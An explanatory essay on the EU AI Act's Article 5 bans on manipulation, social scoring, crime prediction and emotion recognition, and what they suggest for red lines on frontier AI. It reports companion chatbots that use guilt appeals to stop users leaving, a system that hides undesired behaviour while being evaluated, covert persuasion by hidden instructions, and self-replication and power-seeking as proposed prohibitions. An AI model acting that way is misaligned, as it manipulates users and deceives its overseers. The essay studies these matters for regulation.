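# What the enforcement of banned AI practices teaches about red lines for frontier AI

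## The European bans and the idea of a frontier red line

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. Article 5 of the Act bans a short list of AI practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with some exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups want governments to go further and prohibit certain abilities and behaviours of the most advanced AI models, such as giving someone practical help with a biological weapon. People call both kinds of prohibition "red lines". The European bans are already law, with definitions, exceptions, authorities and fines, so they are the closest thing to a trial of the idea. It is less clear how far the results apply to the most advanced models, because legislators wrote Article 5 mostly with other dangers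 in mind.

### What Article 5 bans

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a non-binding reading of Article 5, describes how the Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications, may go on sale if their makers meet requirements such as those for data quality and human oversight. Systems that pose a transparency risk, such as chatbots, must disclose that they are AI. The Act does not regulate systems that pose minimal or no risk.

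A single technology can fall into more than one tier. An employer may not use software that infers the emotions of staff, but the operator of a football stadium may screen the crowd with similar software, which then counts as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes from such cases that Article 5 bans practices, not technologies. Most systems exempted from a ban fall into the high-risk tier, but the requirements of that tier start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, other laws, above all data protection law, have to regulate these systems.

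The amended Article 5, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, contains ten prohibited practices:

- Point (a) bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.
- Point (b) bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort behaviour, again with significant harm as a condition.
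- Point (ba) bans systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.
- Point (bb) bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a defence, for instance for criminal investigators.
- Point (c) bans social scoring, which means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour.
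- Point (d) bans systems that predict whether an individual will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.
- Point (e) bans systems that build or enlarge facial recognition databases by scraping face images indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras.
- Point (f) bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
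- Point (g) bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to work out their race, their politics, whether they belong to a trade union, what they believe in religion or philosophy, or their sex life or orientation.
- Point (h) bans the use of live facial recognition and similar remote identification by or for the police in publicly accessible spaces, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three listed purposes, such as a search for the victim of an abduction.

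Eight of these date from 2024. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of July 2026, added the two on sexual material, (ba) and (bb), after "nudification" apps had spread widely. The list will probably change again, since the Act requires the Commission to review it every year.

The trigger, or what an authority must show before a ban applies, varies considerably between points. In points (a) and (b), it includes harm. In (f), it is largely the place, so the same inference about the same face is legal in one building and illegal in another. In (e), it is a method of collecting data, and the authority does not have to show that the database hurt anyone.

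### Three regulated acts and two roles

Nine of the ten points separately prohibit placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. The Act defines placing on the market as making a system available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Offering online access or a download counts. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, or starting to use one's own, for its intended purpose. The European Commission gives the example of a public authority that builds a scoring system in-house to predict fraud by people on household allowances. The authority puts the system into service when it deploys it, even though it sells nothing. The Act does not define use, but the Commission reads the word broadly to cover deployment at any time after release, as well as misuse.

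Unlike the other prohibitions in Article 5, point (h) bans only use. The article does not stop a company from selling live facial recognition equipment in Europe, but a police force that buys it breaks the law if it uses it in a public square for anything other than a permitted purpose.

The Act places most of the responsibility on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity. An organisation can be both, like the authority with the fraud score. Individual employees who follow their employer's procedures are not deployers, and neither is a private person with a face-recognising doorbell. The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

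Neither party can avoid responsibility entirely by pointing to the other. An employer who reads the emotions of staff breaches point (f) even if the provider's terms of use forbid it. The Commission expects providers to keep off the market any system that is reasonably likely to behave or be used in a prohibited way. It also expects them to build in safeguards, meaning technical and organisational measures that prevent outputs the system could otherwise produce. The text of the eight original bans contains no such duty for providers. The Commission infers it mainly from the words "placing on the market", and a court may not agree. For the two bans of 2026, however, legislators wrote safeguards into the law itself.

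### When the bans began to bind

The Act came into application in stages, and the stages matter for anyone who wants to learn from its enforcement.

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force of the Act |
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | The penalties chapter, apart from fines on providers of general-purpose models; the duties of those providers |
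| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the bans; the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two bans on sexual material |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems, in two groups |

Published accounts give different dates for when the original bans became enforceable. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025. The European Commission gives 2 August 2026, both in its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a notice published on 3 August 2026.

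Both dates come from Article 113, which sets the Act's calendar. The chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, including Article 99, which sets fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice. The one exception is Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, which starts a year later. Article 113 does not give an early date to the procedure for dealing with a suspect system (Article 79) or the right to lodge a complaint (Article 85), so both follow the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Act therefore provided for fines a year before its own procedures for pursuing them applied.

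The European Commission took the view that the bans bound providers and deployers from February 2025, before enforcement by public authorities began, that they covered systems already on the market, and that an affected person could ask a national court for an injunction. Enforcement by public authorities is only four months old, and only days old for the two newest bans. Most of what anyone can learn from Article 5 so far comes from its wording and from older cases under other laws.

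### Frontier models and frontier red lines

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model is the trained network, and a system is what a company builds around it, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. Article 5 applies to systems. The Act deals with models elsewhere, and its nearest term for a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

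Osborne Clarke's text defines the three parts of that term. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Systemic risk is risk that is specific to such capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. The leading model behind ChatGPT is an obvious example of such a model. The definition compares each model with the best of its day, so the threshold rises as the technology improves.

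Providers of these models have duties, but the Act doesn't list things the models must never be able to do. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and mitigate its systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It would decide whether to do so by assessing the particular model, and no article of the Act determines the outcome in advance.

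A frontier red line is a proposed prohibition on a capability, behaviour or use of frontier models, set in advance and meant to hold whatever the benefits. The term has no legal definition. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site connected with the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, describes red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on certain AI behaviours and uses". Its examples of unacceptable uses include social scoring and mass surveillance, which are close to the practices banned by Article 5. Its red lines on behaviour are less like Article 5. One would require AI systems to refuse every request for help with biological weapons, even from a user who tries to trick them into it, and the developer would have to demonstrate before release that the system will comply.

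A model can be capable of something it never does. Suppose a model has learned enough biology to guide someone towards a dangerous pathogen, but its safeguards make it refuse whenever anyone asks. It has crossed a red line defined by capability but not one defined by behaviour. If someone later found a way past the safeguards, it would matter a great deal which kind of line a treaty or statute had adopted.

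### Bright-line rules and standards

Legal theory has long distinguished bright-line rules from standards, which helps in comparing prohibitions as different as these. An official can establish a breach of a bright-line rule from stated facts, with little weighing of circumstances. If the speed limit is 100 km/h, for example, a driver at 110 has broken it whatever the weather, the traffic or the driver's skill. A standard leaves the weighing to whoever applies it. Under a duty to drive carefully, a court must consider the weather, the traffic and much else before deciding whether 110 was too fast.

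*Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis by Kaplow (1992), distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply. To set a speed limit, someone must work out in advance how fast is too fast on a given kind of road. A legislature that writes "drive carefully" leaves that work to every driver, police officer and judge who later faces the question.

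The extra work of drafting a rule is worthwhile when the same situation recurs often, as it does on roads. Frontier models are few, and each new one differs from the last, so a standard might look like the better choice if effort were the only concern. The case for rules at the frontier has to rest on timing instead. If a harm is irreversible, deciding what the law requires after it has happened is of little use.

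The weakness of rules is that they cover too much or too little. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made this central to his account in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule rests on a generalisation, for example that driving above a certain speed is dangerous, and it still binds people in cases where the generalisation is false. A speed limit applies to an expert who would endanger nobody by breaking it on an empty motorway at dawn, but it does not catch a driver who endangers others by keeping to it on black ice. Judith Wagner DeCew's review of the book gives the example of the American drinking age, which misses people over 21 who cannot handle alcohol. She notes that Schauer does not regard such mismatches as a defect, though they do raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. Schauer also treats rules as a way of allocating power. Whoever writes the speed limit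 decides what counts as too fast, and the officer who enforces it cannot change that decision.

Only parts of Article 5 come close to being bright-line rules, although it looks like a list of them. To apply point (e), on scraping faces, a regulator has to establish little more than a database, a source and an indiscriminate method of collection. Point (a), on manipulation, is much closer to a standard, because someone has to judge whether a technique "materially" distorted behaviour, whether it "appreciably" impaired a decision and whether the harm was "significant". The European Commission expects a case-by-case assessment throughout.

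Proposed red lines for frontier AI vary in the same way. The OECD-hosted explainer *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* treats self-replication, where a system copies itself without human approval, as fairly easy to define because it consists of identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is far harder to define, because a system gathering computing power for a harmless task may look much like one gathering it for a harmful purpose. Even if a legislature banned both in equally firm language, the ban on self-replication would be a rule and the ban on power-seeking a standard.

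Anyone drafting a ban, whether on a practice or a capability, has to decide five things: what triggers it, what it exempts, when it begins to apply, how an authority proves a breach, and who enforces it. These decisions are simple for a speed limit. Driving above a set speed triggers it, ambulances on call are exempt, it applies as soon as a car enters the road, a radar gun supplies the proof, and the police enforce it. The drafters of a ban on models that can help build a biological weapon would have to argue over all five, starting with whether a model that can help but refuses triggers the ban.

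## Bans that depend on proof of harm: manipulative AI

Point (a), on manipulation, and point (b), on exploiting vulnerable people, are the only prohibitions in Article 5 that require significant harm. For either ban to apply, the national market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems and can impose fines, has to show that the system used a certain technique or exploited a certain vulnerability, that this distorted somebody's behaviour, and that the distorted behaviour led to the harm.

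### What the authority has to show

Under point (a), the technique must be subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. The Act defines none of these terms, so the European Commission explains them in its guidelines. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

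*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how regulators deal with AI falsehoods, takes the word "purposefully" in the ban to require proof of a manipulative purpose. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that the word attributes strategic intentions to software. The Commission reads it loosely. It considers that the ban can cover a system that learned manipulation from its training data, even if nobody intended this, unless the behaviour is merely incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. A court might read the word more strictly. One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that recognises it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards, which is familiar to people who follow frontier models. Even then, the ban applies only if significant harm is reasonably likely.

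Point (b) requires the exploitation of a vulnerability, rather than the use of a technique as in point (a). The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as living in extreme poverty, belonging to an ethnic minority or being a refugee. Loneliness does not count because anyone can be lonely, so a company that exploits people's loneliness can breach only point (a).

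The technique or exploitation must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so the authority does not have to prove that anyone wanted the distortion. Under point (a), the technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and the person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Point (b) does not require impairment, since its victims are already less able to protect themselves. The Commission takes its test from consumer law and asks how an average member of the targeted group would react. If a system tailors its messages to one individual, the authority may consider how that individual would react instead.

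The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the victim is. Serious illness is significant harm, for example, but bruises are not. There must also be a plausible causal link, and the provider or deployer must have been able to foresee the harm. Harm from outside factors does not count. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life.

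Lawful persuasion is outside the ban. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. The Commission draws a similar line, but also considers openness, consent and whose interests the technique serves. A language app may use subliminal techniques if the learner knows about them and agrees. A shop manipulates its customers if it secretly reads their emotions to offer a higher price when they are most likely to pay it.

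### A companion chatbot that discourages a user from leaving

Suppose a 34-year-old woman in Lyon starts using a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, after a divorce. She is distressed and talks to it every evening. Whenever she writes that she is going to bed, it replies that it will be alone all night and begs her not to go, and she often stays for another hour. Four months later, a doctor treats her for severe depression.

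Replies like these are common. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye 1,200 times across six popular companion apps. The companions responded to 37% of the goodbyes with a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something.

The authority could probably prove that the messages use a manipulative technique. They appeal to guilt and are timed for when she is leaving, which fits the Commission's description of manipulation, and the chat logs preserve them. They are not subliminal, since she reads every one. If the company replies that the model learned this behavior in training, the company will have to explain why it took no precautions against a pattern that outsiders found with scripted conversations.

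Point (b) would not cover her, because neither divorce nor loneliness is a "specific social or economic situation". If she were 15, or if the app exploited a long-term mental illness, point (b) would apply and the authority would not have to address whether her decisions were informed.

Distortion is harder to prove. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and that anger and curiosity drove the increase, not enjoyment. This is good evidence that the messages change behaviour, but weaker evidence that they impair anyone's ability to decide, because a person who stays to argue with the chatbot may know exactly what she is doing. The authority could answer that the Act's preamble also covers people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it.

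Her depression is clearly significant harm, but the case would probably fail on causation. She was distressed before she downloaded the app, and a divorce is the kind of outside event that the Commission would disregard. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) defines harm by comparison with two hypothetical situations, one without the companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. The second comparison fits better because she complains about the farewells, not about having a companion. But nobody can observe how she would have fared with that design. The company could switch the messages off for a random half of its users and compare the two groups' health six months later, but it has little reason to run such a trial, and the authority can't run one itself because it has no app.

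Because the ban also covers harm that is "reasonably likely", the authority does not have to prove what happened to her if it can show that significant harm is likely among users in general. To show this, it needs some idea of how often the harm occurs. The experiments on farewells do not provide that, because they measured engagement and users' reactions, not depression or self-harm. The Commission's own examples depend on the same missing information. It lists a companion app that fosters emotional dependence, and may lead to suicidal behaviour, as a case of psychological harm. It places another humanlike and engaging companion outside the ban, on the assumption that serious harm and unhealthy attachment are unlikely.

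### Scam deepfakes

Fraud is easier to prove. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first annual review of the bans, points (a) and (b) may cover AI systems intended for scams if there is significant financial harm and a plausible causal link. If a man hears his daughter's cloned voice begging for help and transfers €9,000, the technique is deceptive, his bank has a record of the loss, and nothing else explains why he paid. Sexual deepfakes, by contrast, fell outside both points because their makers do not manipulate the person depicted into doing anything.

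It is less clear whom the authority would pursue. The fraudster is hard to find and can already be prosecuted under criminal law. The provider of the voice-cloning tool is easier to find, but can reply that the tool also produces audiobooks. The outcome would depend on what misuse the provider could foresee and which safeguards it installed.

Significant harm could also be hard to prove when each victim loses only a small amount. The Commission considers the number of victims when assessing whether harm is significant, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. A gang that took €40 from each of 50,000 people would have stolen €2 million, but it might not have significantly harmed any one of them. The review does not resolve this issue and proposes monitoring how national practice develops.

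### What experiments can prove about influence

Financial records seldom prove harm from manipulation, so an authority would often have to rely on experiments. The most realistic one so far concerns political opinion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

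Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on whether the state should pay everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on this question may be zero. The open conversation moved opinion by 21 points. Lack of exposure explains part of the gap. The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the argument, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create openings. But among users who did see it, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation.

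A company accused of covert manipulation would cite this study. The authority could reply that the researchers deliberately kept the hidden instructions mild, that participants knew they were in a study, and that voters' views on basic income don't reliably predict what a distressed person would do.

Even the larger effect is weak evidence about any one person. Suppose 30 in 100 users would have ended up on the chatbot's side anyway, and an open conversation raises this to 51. If the conversation pushed nobody in the opposite direction, 21 of those 51 people, or 41%, hold their opinion because of it. For any one of the 51, the conversation more likely than not made no difference. With covert argument, the share is 1 in 31, or about 3%. The Commission requires only a plausible link, so 41% might be enough, but 3% probably would not. The authority would still have to show that the opinion led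 to a harmful decision.

Other experiments have measured decisions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. They attribute AI's advantage mainly to the amount of information it can deliver quickly. That sounds more like lawful persuasion than manipulation, and a donation to charity is not a significant harm.

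Showing that an AI system uses manipulative techniques does not prove that they work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The studies measured outcomes short of significant harm, because inflicting real harm on participants would be unethical. Experiments can therefore support the claim that a system influences people, but they cannot test whether that influence leads to significant harm.

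An authority also can't count on victims to complain. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories. Chatbots that promoted the theory got higher ratings for informativeness than chatbots that debunked it. In the basic income experiment, users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them. Chat records are better evidence than users' impressions, at least for proving the technique. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could detect it by comparing answers to the same prompts over time.

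### Intent as the trigger

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime (Texas Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, 2025). The state must prove this intention, but it does not have to show that anyone followed the encouragement or came to harm.

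A test of intent to encourage self-harm would not fit the companion case, because the company wanted longer conversations. Even a memo in which managers chose guilt appeals for that reason would not show that they aimed to encourage self-harm. If a chatbot learned to encourage self-harm because such conversations kept people online, it might have done so without anyone intending it. The bill as introduced also prohibited AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices, under a heading about informed decision-making. That provision would have come closer to covering the companion's farewells, but the Texas Legislature left it out of the enacted chapter.

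Evidence of intent is usually inside the company. After a complaint, the state's attorney general can demand "high-level" descriptions of a system's purpose, inputs and outputs, as well as its known limitations and safeguards. The attorney general can demand internal messages, where evidence of intent is most likely to be found, only under a general clause on other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation. The law also presumes that a company took reasonable care until the state shows otherwise. A company that corrects the violation within 60 days and documents the correction avoids a lawsuit. Although the ban covers development, the attorney general cannot seek a penalty for a system that nobody has yet deployed.

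### Whether the harm threshold empties the ban

Critics of Article 5 think the European test is too demanding as well. *Beyond Accuracy* argues that the threshold of significant harm leaves out a growing class of systems that mislead people with plausible answers containing no outright falsehood. A distinction from Akbulut and colleagues helps explain the complaint. Manipulation does "process harm" whenever it bypasses a person's reasoning, and "outcome harm" only if the person ends up worse off. Article 5 bans manipulation only for its outcome harm.

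The usual reply, that ordinary advertising would be illegal without the threshold, goes too far. The Act's preamble does say that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. But EU consumer law already forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices without any threshold of significant harm, as the European Commission acknowledges, and advertising remains widespread in Europe. Without the threshold, an authority applying point (a) would still have to prove a prohibited technique and an appreciable impairment.

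A better argument for the harm threshold is that some manipulation benefits people. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help smokers quit, and fake phishing messages that teach staff to recognise real ones. Without the threshold, both could be illegal and expose their makers to heavy fines. Legislators could exempt such uses by name, but they would have to think of them in advance. The ban can still cover fraud and direct incitement to suicide, but the threshold makes it very hard to apply to gradual psychological harm, which is the main worry about AI companions.

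### Harms that must be stopped before they occur

The words "reasonably likely" allow an authority to act before anyone is hurt, but the authority still needs evidence that harm is likely. For companion apps, that evidence can come from complaints, medical records and leaked company research, though people suffer while it builds up. For a model that could help someone release a dangerous pathogen, regulators cannot wait for enough cases to estimate a probability, and no ethics board would approve an experiment to measure it. Researchers can measure only substitutes for the harm, and experts will disagree about how well a substitute predicts a catastrophe. If a ban applies only when harm is likely, the developer can use that disagreement as a defence.

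Legislators who want to prevent this kind of harm should therefore judge its likelihood when they write the prohibition, so that the authority doesn't have to prove it. The prohibition can then apply to something an inspector can observe. For example, a rule for companion apps might forbid chatbots from answering a goodbye with an appeal to guilt or fear. An inspector could test for that with scripted farewells, as De Freitas and colleagues did, without finding out why the woman in Lyon became depressed. The rule would also catch some harmless products, such as a comic game character who sulks when the player leaves, and its drafters would have to decide whether to accept that or write an exception.

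## Bans that depend on context: social scoring

The ban on social scoring in Article 5, point (c), depends on where the data behind a score came from and what treatment the score leads to. It does not depend on significant harm.

### What counts as social scoring

Point (c) applies when an AI system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time", using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The score must also lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment. That treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour or its gravity.

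The European Commission reads most of these terms broadly in its guidelines. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Treatment is unfavourable if someone fares worse than others, so an extra inspection is enough even if it does no damage. Rewards can count too, because moving one family up a housing list pushes other families down. The score must play a "sufficiently important role" in the treatment, but it need not be the only reason for it. A provider can breach the ban before any such treatment occurs if its system is capable of leading to it.

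The ban covers companies as well as public bodies. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, covered only public authorities and those acting for them, but *Recital 31* in the final preamble refers to scoring by "public or private actors". Under the same recital, the ban does not affect lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose. In principle, the ban also excludes scores given to companies and passengers' star ratings of a driver, unless an AI system combines those ratings with other data to judge the driver.

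### Cases that differ in one fact

According to the European Commission, a welfare agency that uses AI to predict fraud by recipients of household allowances breaches the ban if the system relies on a recipient's behaviour on social media, performance at work or spouse's nationality. The agency does not breach the ban if the system uses only lawfully collected data that are relevant to the allowance, such as household income. The agency, its purpose and the people it investigates are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the data are "unrelated" to the allowance.

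The same test applies in the private sector. A bank may score a borrower on income, expenses and debts, but a credit agency may not lower a home loan applicant's score because of unrelated personal characteristics. A car insurer may charge more when a device in the car records speeding, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. A life insurer may not set its premiums using unrelated spending data from the customer's bank.

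Other cases depend on whether the treatment is "disproportionate". The Commission imagines a municipality that scores residents' trustworthiness on things like late library books, too little volunteering and rubbish left out on the wrong day, and withdraws benefits from those with low scores. If it used the library records only to stop lending books to people who return them late, it would probably be within the law.

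Outsiders can detect disproportionate treatment more easily than the use of unrelated data. A resident who loses a benefit has the letter that stopped it. But a woman whom the welfare agency selects for inspection does not know that her husband's nationality raised her score. Only the provider and the deployer can list the data used to calculate it. The Commission expects them to do so when a market surveillance authority checks, and to demonstrate that the scoring is legitimate. That would help the authority considerably, but Article 5 does not shift the burden of proof to providers and deployers, and a court reviewing a large fine might still require the authority to prove its case.

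The woman could also ask for an explanation herself. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Future of Privacy Forum discusses, the EU Court of Justice held that people have a right to meaningful information about automated decisions, including the procedures and principles behind a score.

Even with a full list of inputs, people can disagree about which data are unrelated. If people without internet access committed more benefit fraud, the agency could argue that internet access is relevant. But if predictive value were enough, the ban on unrelated data would cover almost nothing, because developers usually keep a variable in a model because it improves the prediction. The Commission therefore asks whether the data have an "apparent connection" with the purpose and whether people would reasonably expect this use of them. Its own answers are not always convincing. For example, it treats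 a refugee's behaviour in a camp as relevant to decisions about employment, which many people would dispute.

Credit scoring is a clearer case because another law already sets many of the rules on which data lenders may use. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and forbids them to use data from social networks or sensitive categories of data, such as health. An inspector can check a lender's inputs against those rules, but has to rely on national law when checking a welfare agency, and that law may be much vaguer.

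### Benefit fraud and credit scores

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in January 2021, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The European Commission's examples of a breach include a similar case, in which a tax authority profiles parents by criteria such as low income and dual nationality, stops their benefits, demands repayment and denies them the usual repayment arrangements. The Commission considers that this system meets both alternatives in point (c), since it uses unrelated data and the treatment is disproportionate. A system like this would probably be illegal today, but Article 5 would not apply if officials stopped a family's payments without any AI score, however badly they treated the family.

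The Dutch tax authority also kept a fraud register, the *Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening*, which collected suspicions from its own systems, other public bodies and third parties. As the Future of Privacy Forum recounts, the Dutch data protection authority found that the register had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. The data protection authority did not have to prove that the register was AI. Article 5 might not cover the register, because the Act applies only to AI systems, which infer their outputs from data. Software that stores officials' suspicions and shows them to other officials does not make such inferences.

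SyRI, another Dutch system, combined data from several public bodies to flag people for investigation of possible benefit or tax fraud. The legislation listed the permitted data, but in categories as broad as employment, fines, housing, education and debts. In 2020, a court in The Hague found that SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the state had not disclosed enough about the model for anyone to check it. Under Article 5, the same secrecy could protect the state, because an enforcement authority that cannot see the inputs cannot show that they were unrelated. The outcome for a system like SyRI could depend on whether courts accept the Commission's view of who must prove what.

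Poland's scheme for profiling unemployed people, which ended after it was found unconstitutional, raises doubts about other parts of the definition. The European Commission counts a similar system as a breach, in which a labour agency interviews jobseekers and scores them on age and education, but also on marital status, chronic illness and addiction. Yet the Commission also reads the phrase "over a certain period of time" as excluding one-off ratings based on data from a very specific context, and the agency could argue that a single interview produces such a rating. If officials had set the points for each answer themselves, the scheme would probably not be an AI system either.

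The Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, concerned an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. SCHUFA's software used the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person was to repay a loan. The Court held that producing this score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. On a narrower reading, neither company would make such a decision, because the agency would only supply the score and a bank employee would formally approve or refuse the loan.

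Article 5 would not prohibit a SCHUFA score that used only relevant financial data and led to proportionate treatment. The ruling still matters for the ban because the Commission applies the same reasoning to point (c). Two organisations cannot avoid responsibility by dividing the work, so a score can trigger the ban even if one company produces it and another acts on it.

### Crime prediction and the word "solely"

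Point (d), on crime prediction, covers only predictions "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. It does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

The European Commission's examples of a breach include a police force that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. In a permitted example, the police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they discussed buying weapons with others in dark web chat groups. An AI system then combines location-based crime predictions with number plate records of their cars. This use is permitted because the suspicion is based on the chats, which a judge can ask to see.

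The word "solely" gives a police force several ways to redesign a prohibited system:

- **Adding an input.** The force could add something trivial, such as an old parking fine, and argue that the prediction no longer rests solely on profiling. The Commission replies that additions must be "real, substantial and meaningful", but those words are not in the Act.
- **Adding a person.** An officer could approve each prediction. According to the Commission, this is not enough unless the officer's own assessment already rests on facts linked to a crime.

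Other limits of the ban leave room for redesign. Point (d) covers only criminal offences, so a tax authority could use the same data on dual nationality and number of children to predict "irregularities" instead of tax crimes. The Commission accepts that predictions of administrative offences fall outside the ban, even if the resulting checks uncover possible crimes. Point (c) might still apply, and courts do not have to accept a country's own label for an offence. A police force could also score neighbourhoods instead of people. The Commission allows this unless the neighbourhood's score becomes part of an individual's profile, but residents would still face more patrols.

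Legislators wrote "solely" because without it, police might be unable to use AI in any investigation that took account of a suspect's address. In another of the Commission's permitted examples, a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial uses a tool trained on factors that include income, employment status and social behaviour. A prediction about a random member of the public based on the same factors could be illegal.

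The exclusion for human assessments suggests a better way to draft the ban. A law could forbid police to score anyone's risk of offending unless they already had a verifiable fact linking that person to a crime. The police would then have to produce that fact, whereas the present wording requires a regulator to show that nothing of substance except profiling influenced the result. Police also could not avoid the ban by adding a parking fine to the model's inputs.

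### Emotion recognition and a list of places

Under point (f), on emotion recognition at work and in education, whether a use is banned usually depends on where it takes place, which is much easier to check than the source of a variable. In the European Commission's examples, a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. If software analysed both voices on the same call, only the analysis of the employee would be illegal. An app that reads a learner's emotions is outside the ban if the learner chooses to use it at home, but prohibited if a school requires it.

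Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, explains the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education partly by saying that AI cannot reliably infer emotions (*Forbudt brug af AI*). But that would be just as true in shops, which the ban does not cover. The choice of places makes more sense as a response to unequal power, the reason given in the Act's preamble, since an employee who objects may lose their job, while a customer can leave.

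British call centres are outside the EU, but they show how scoring can affect workers. Pannini and Benassi (2026) report in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* that 81.3% of survey respondents in telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis. Union representatives described sentiment scores that can change variable pay by up to 40%.

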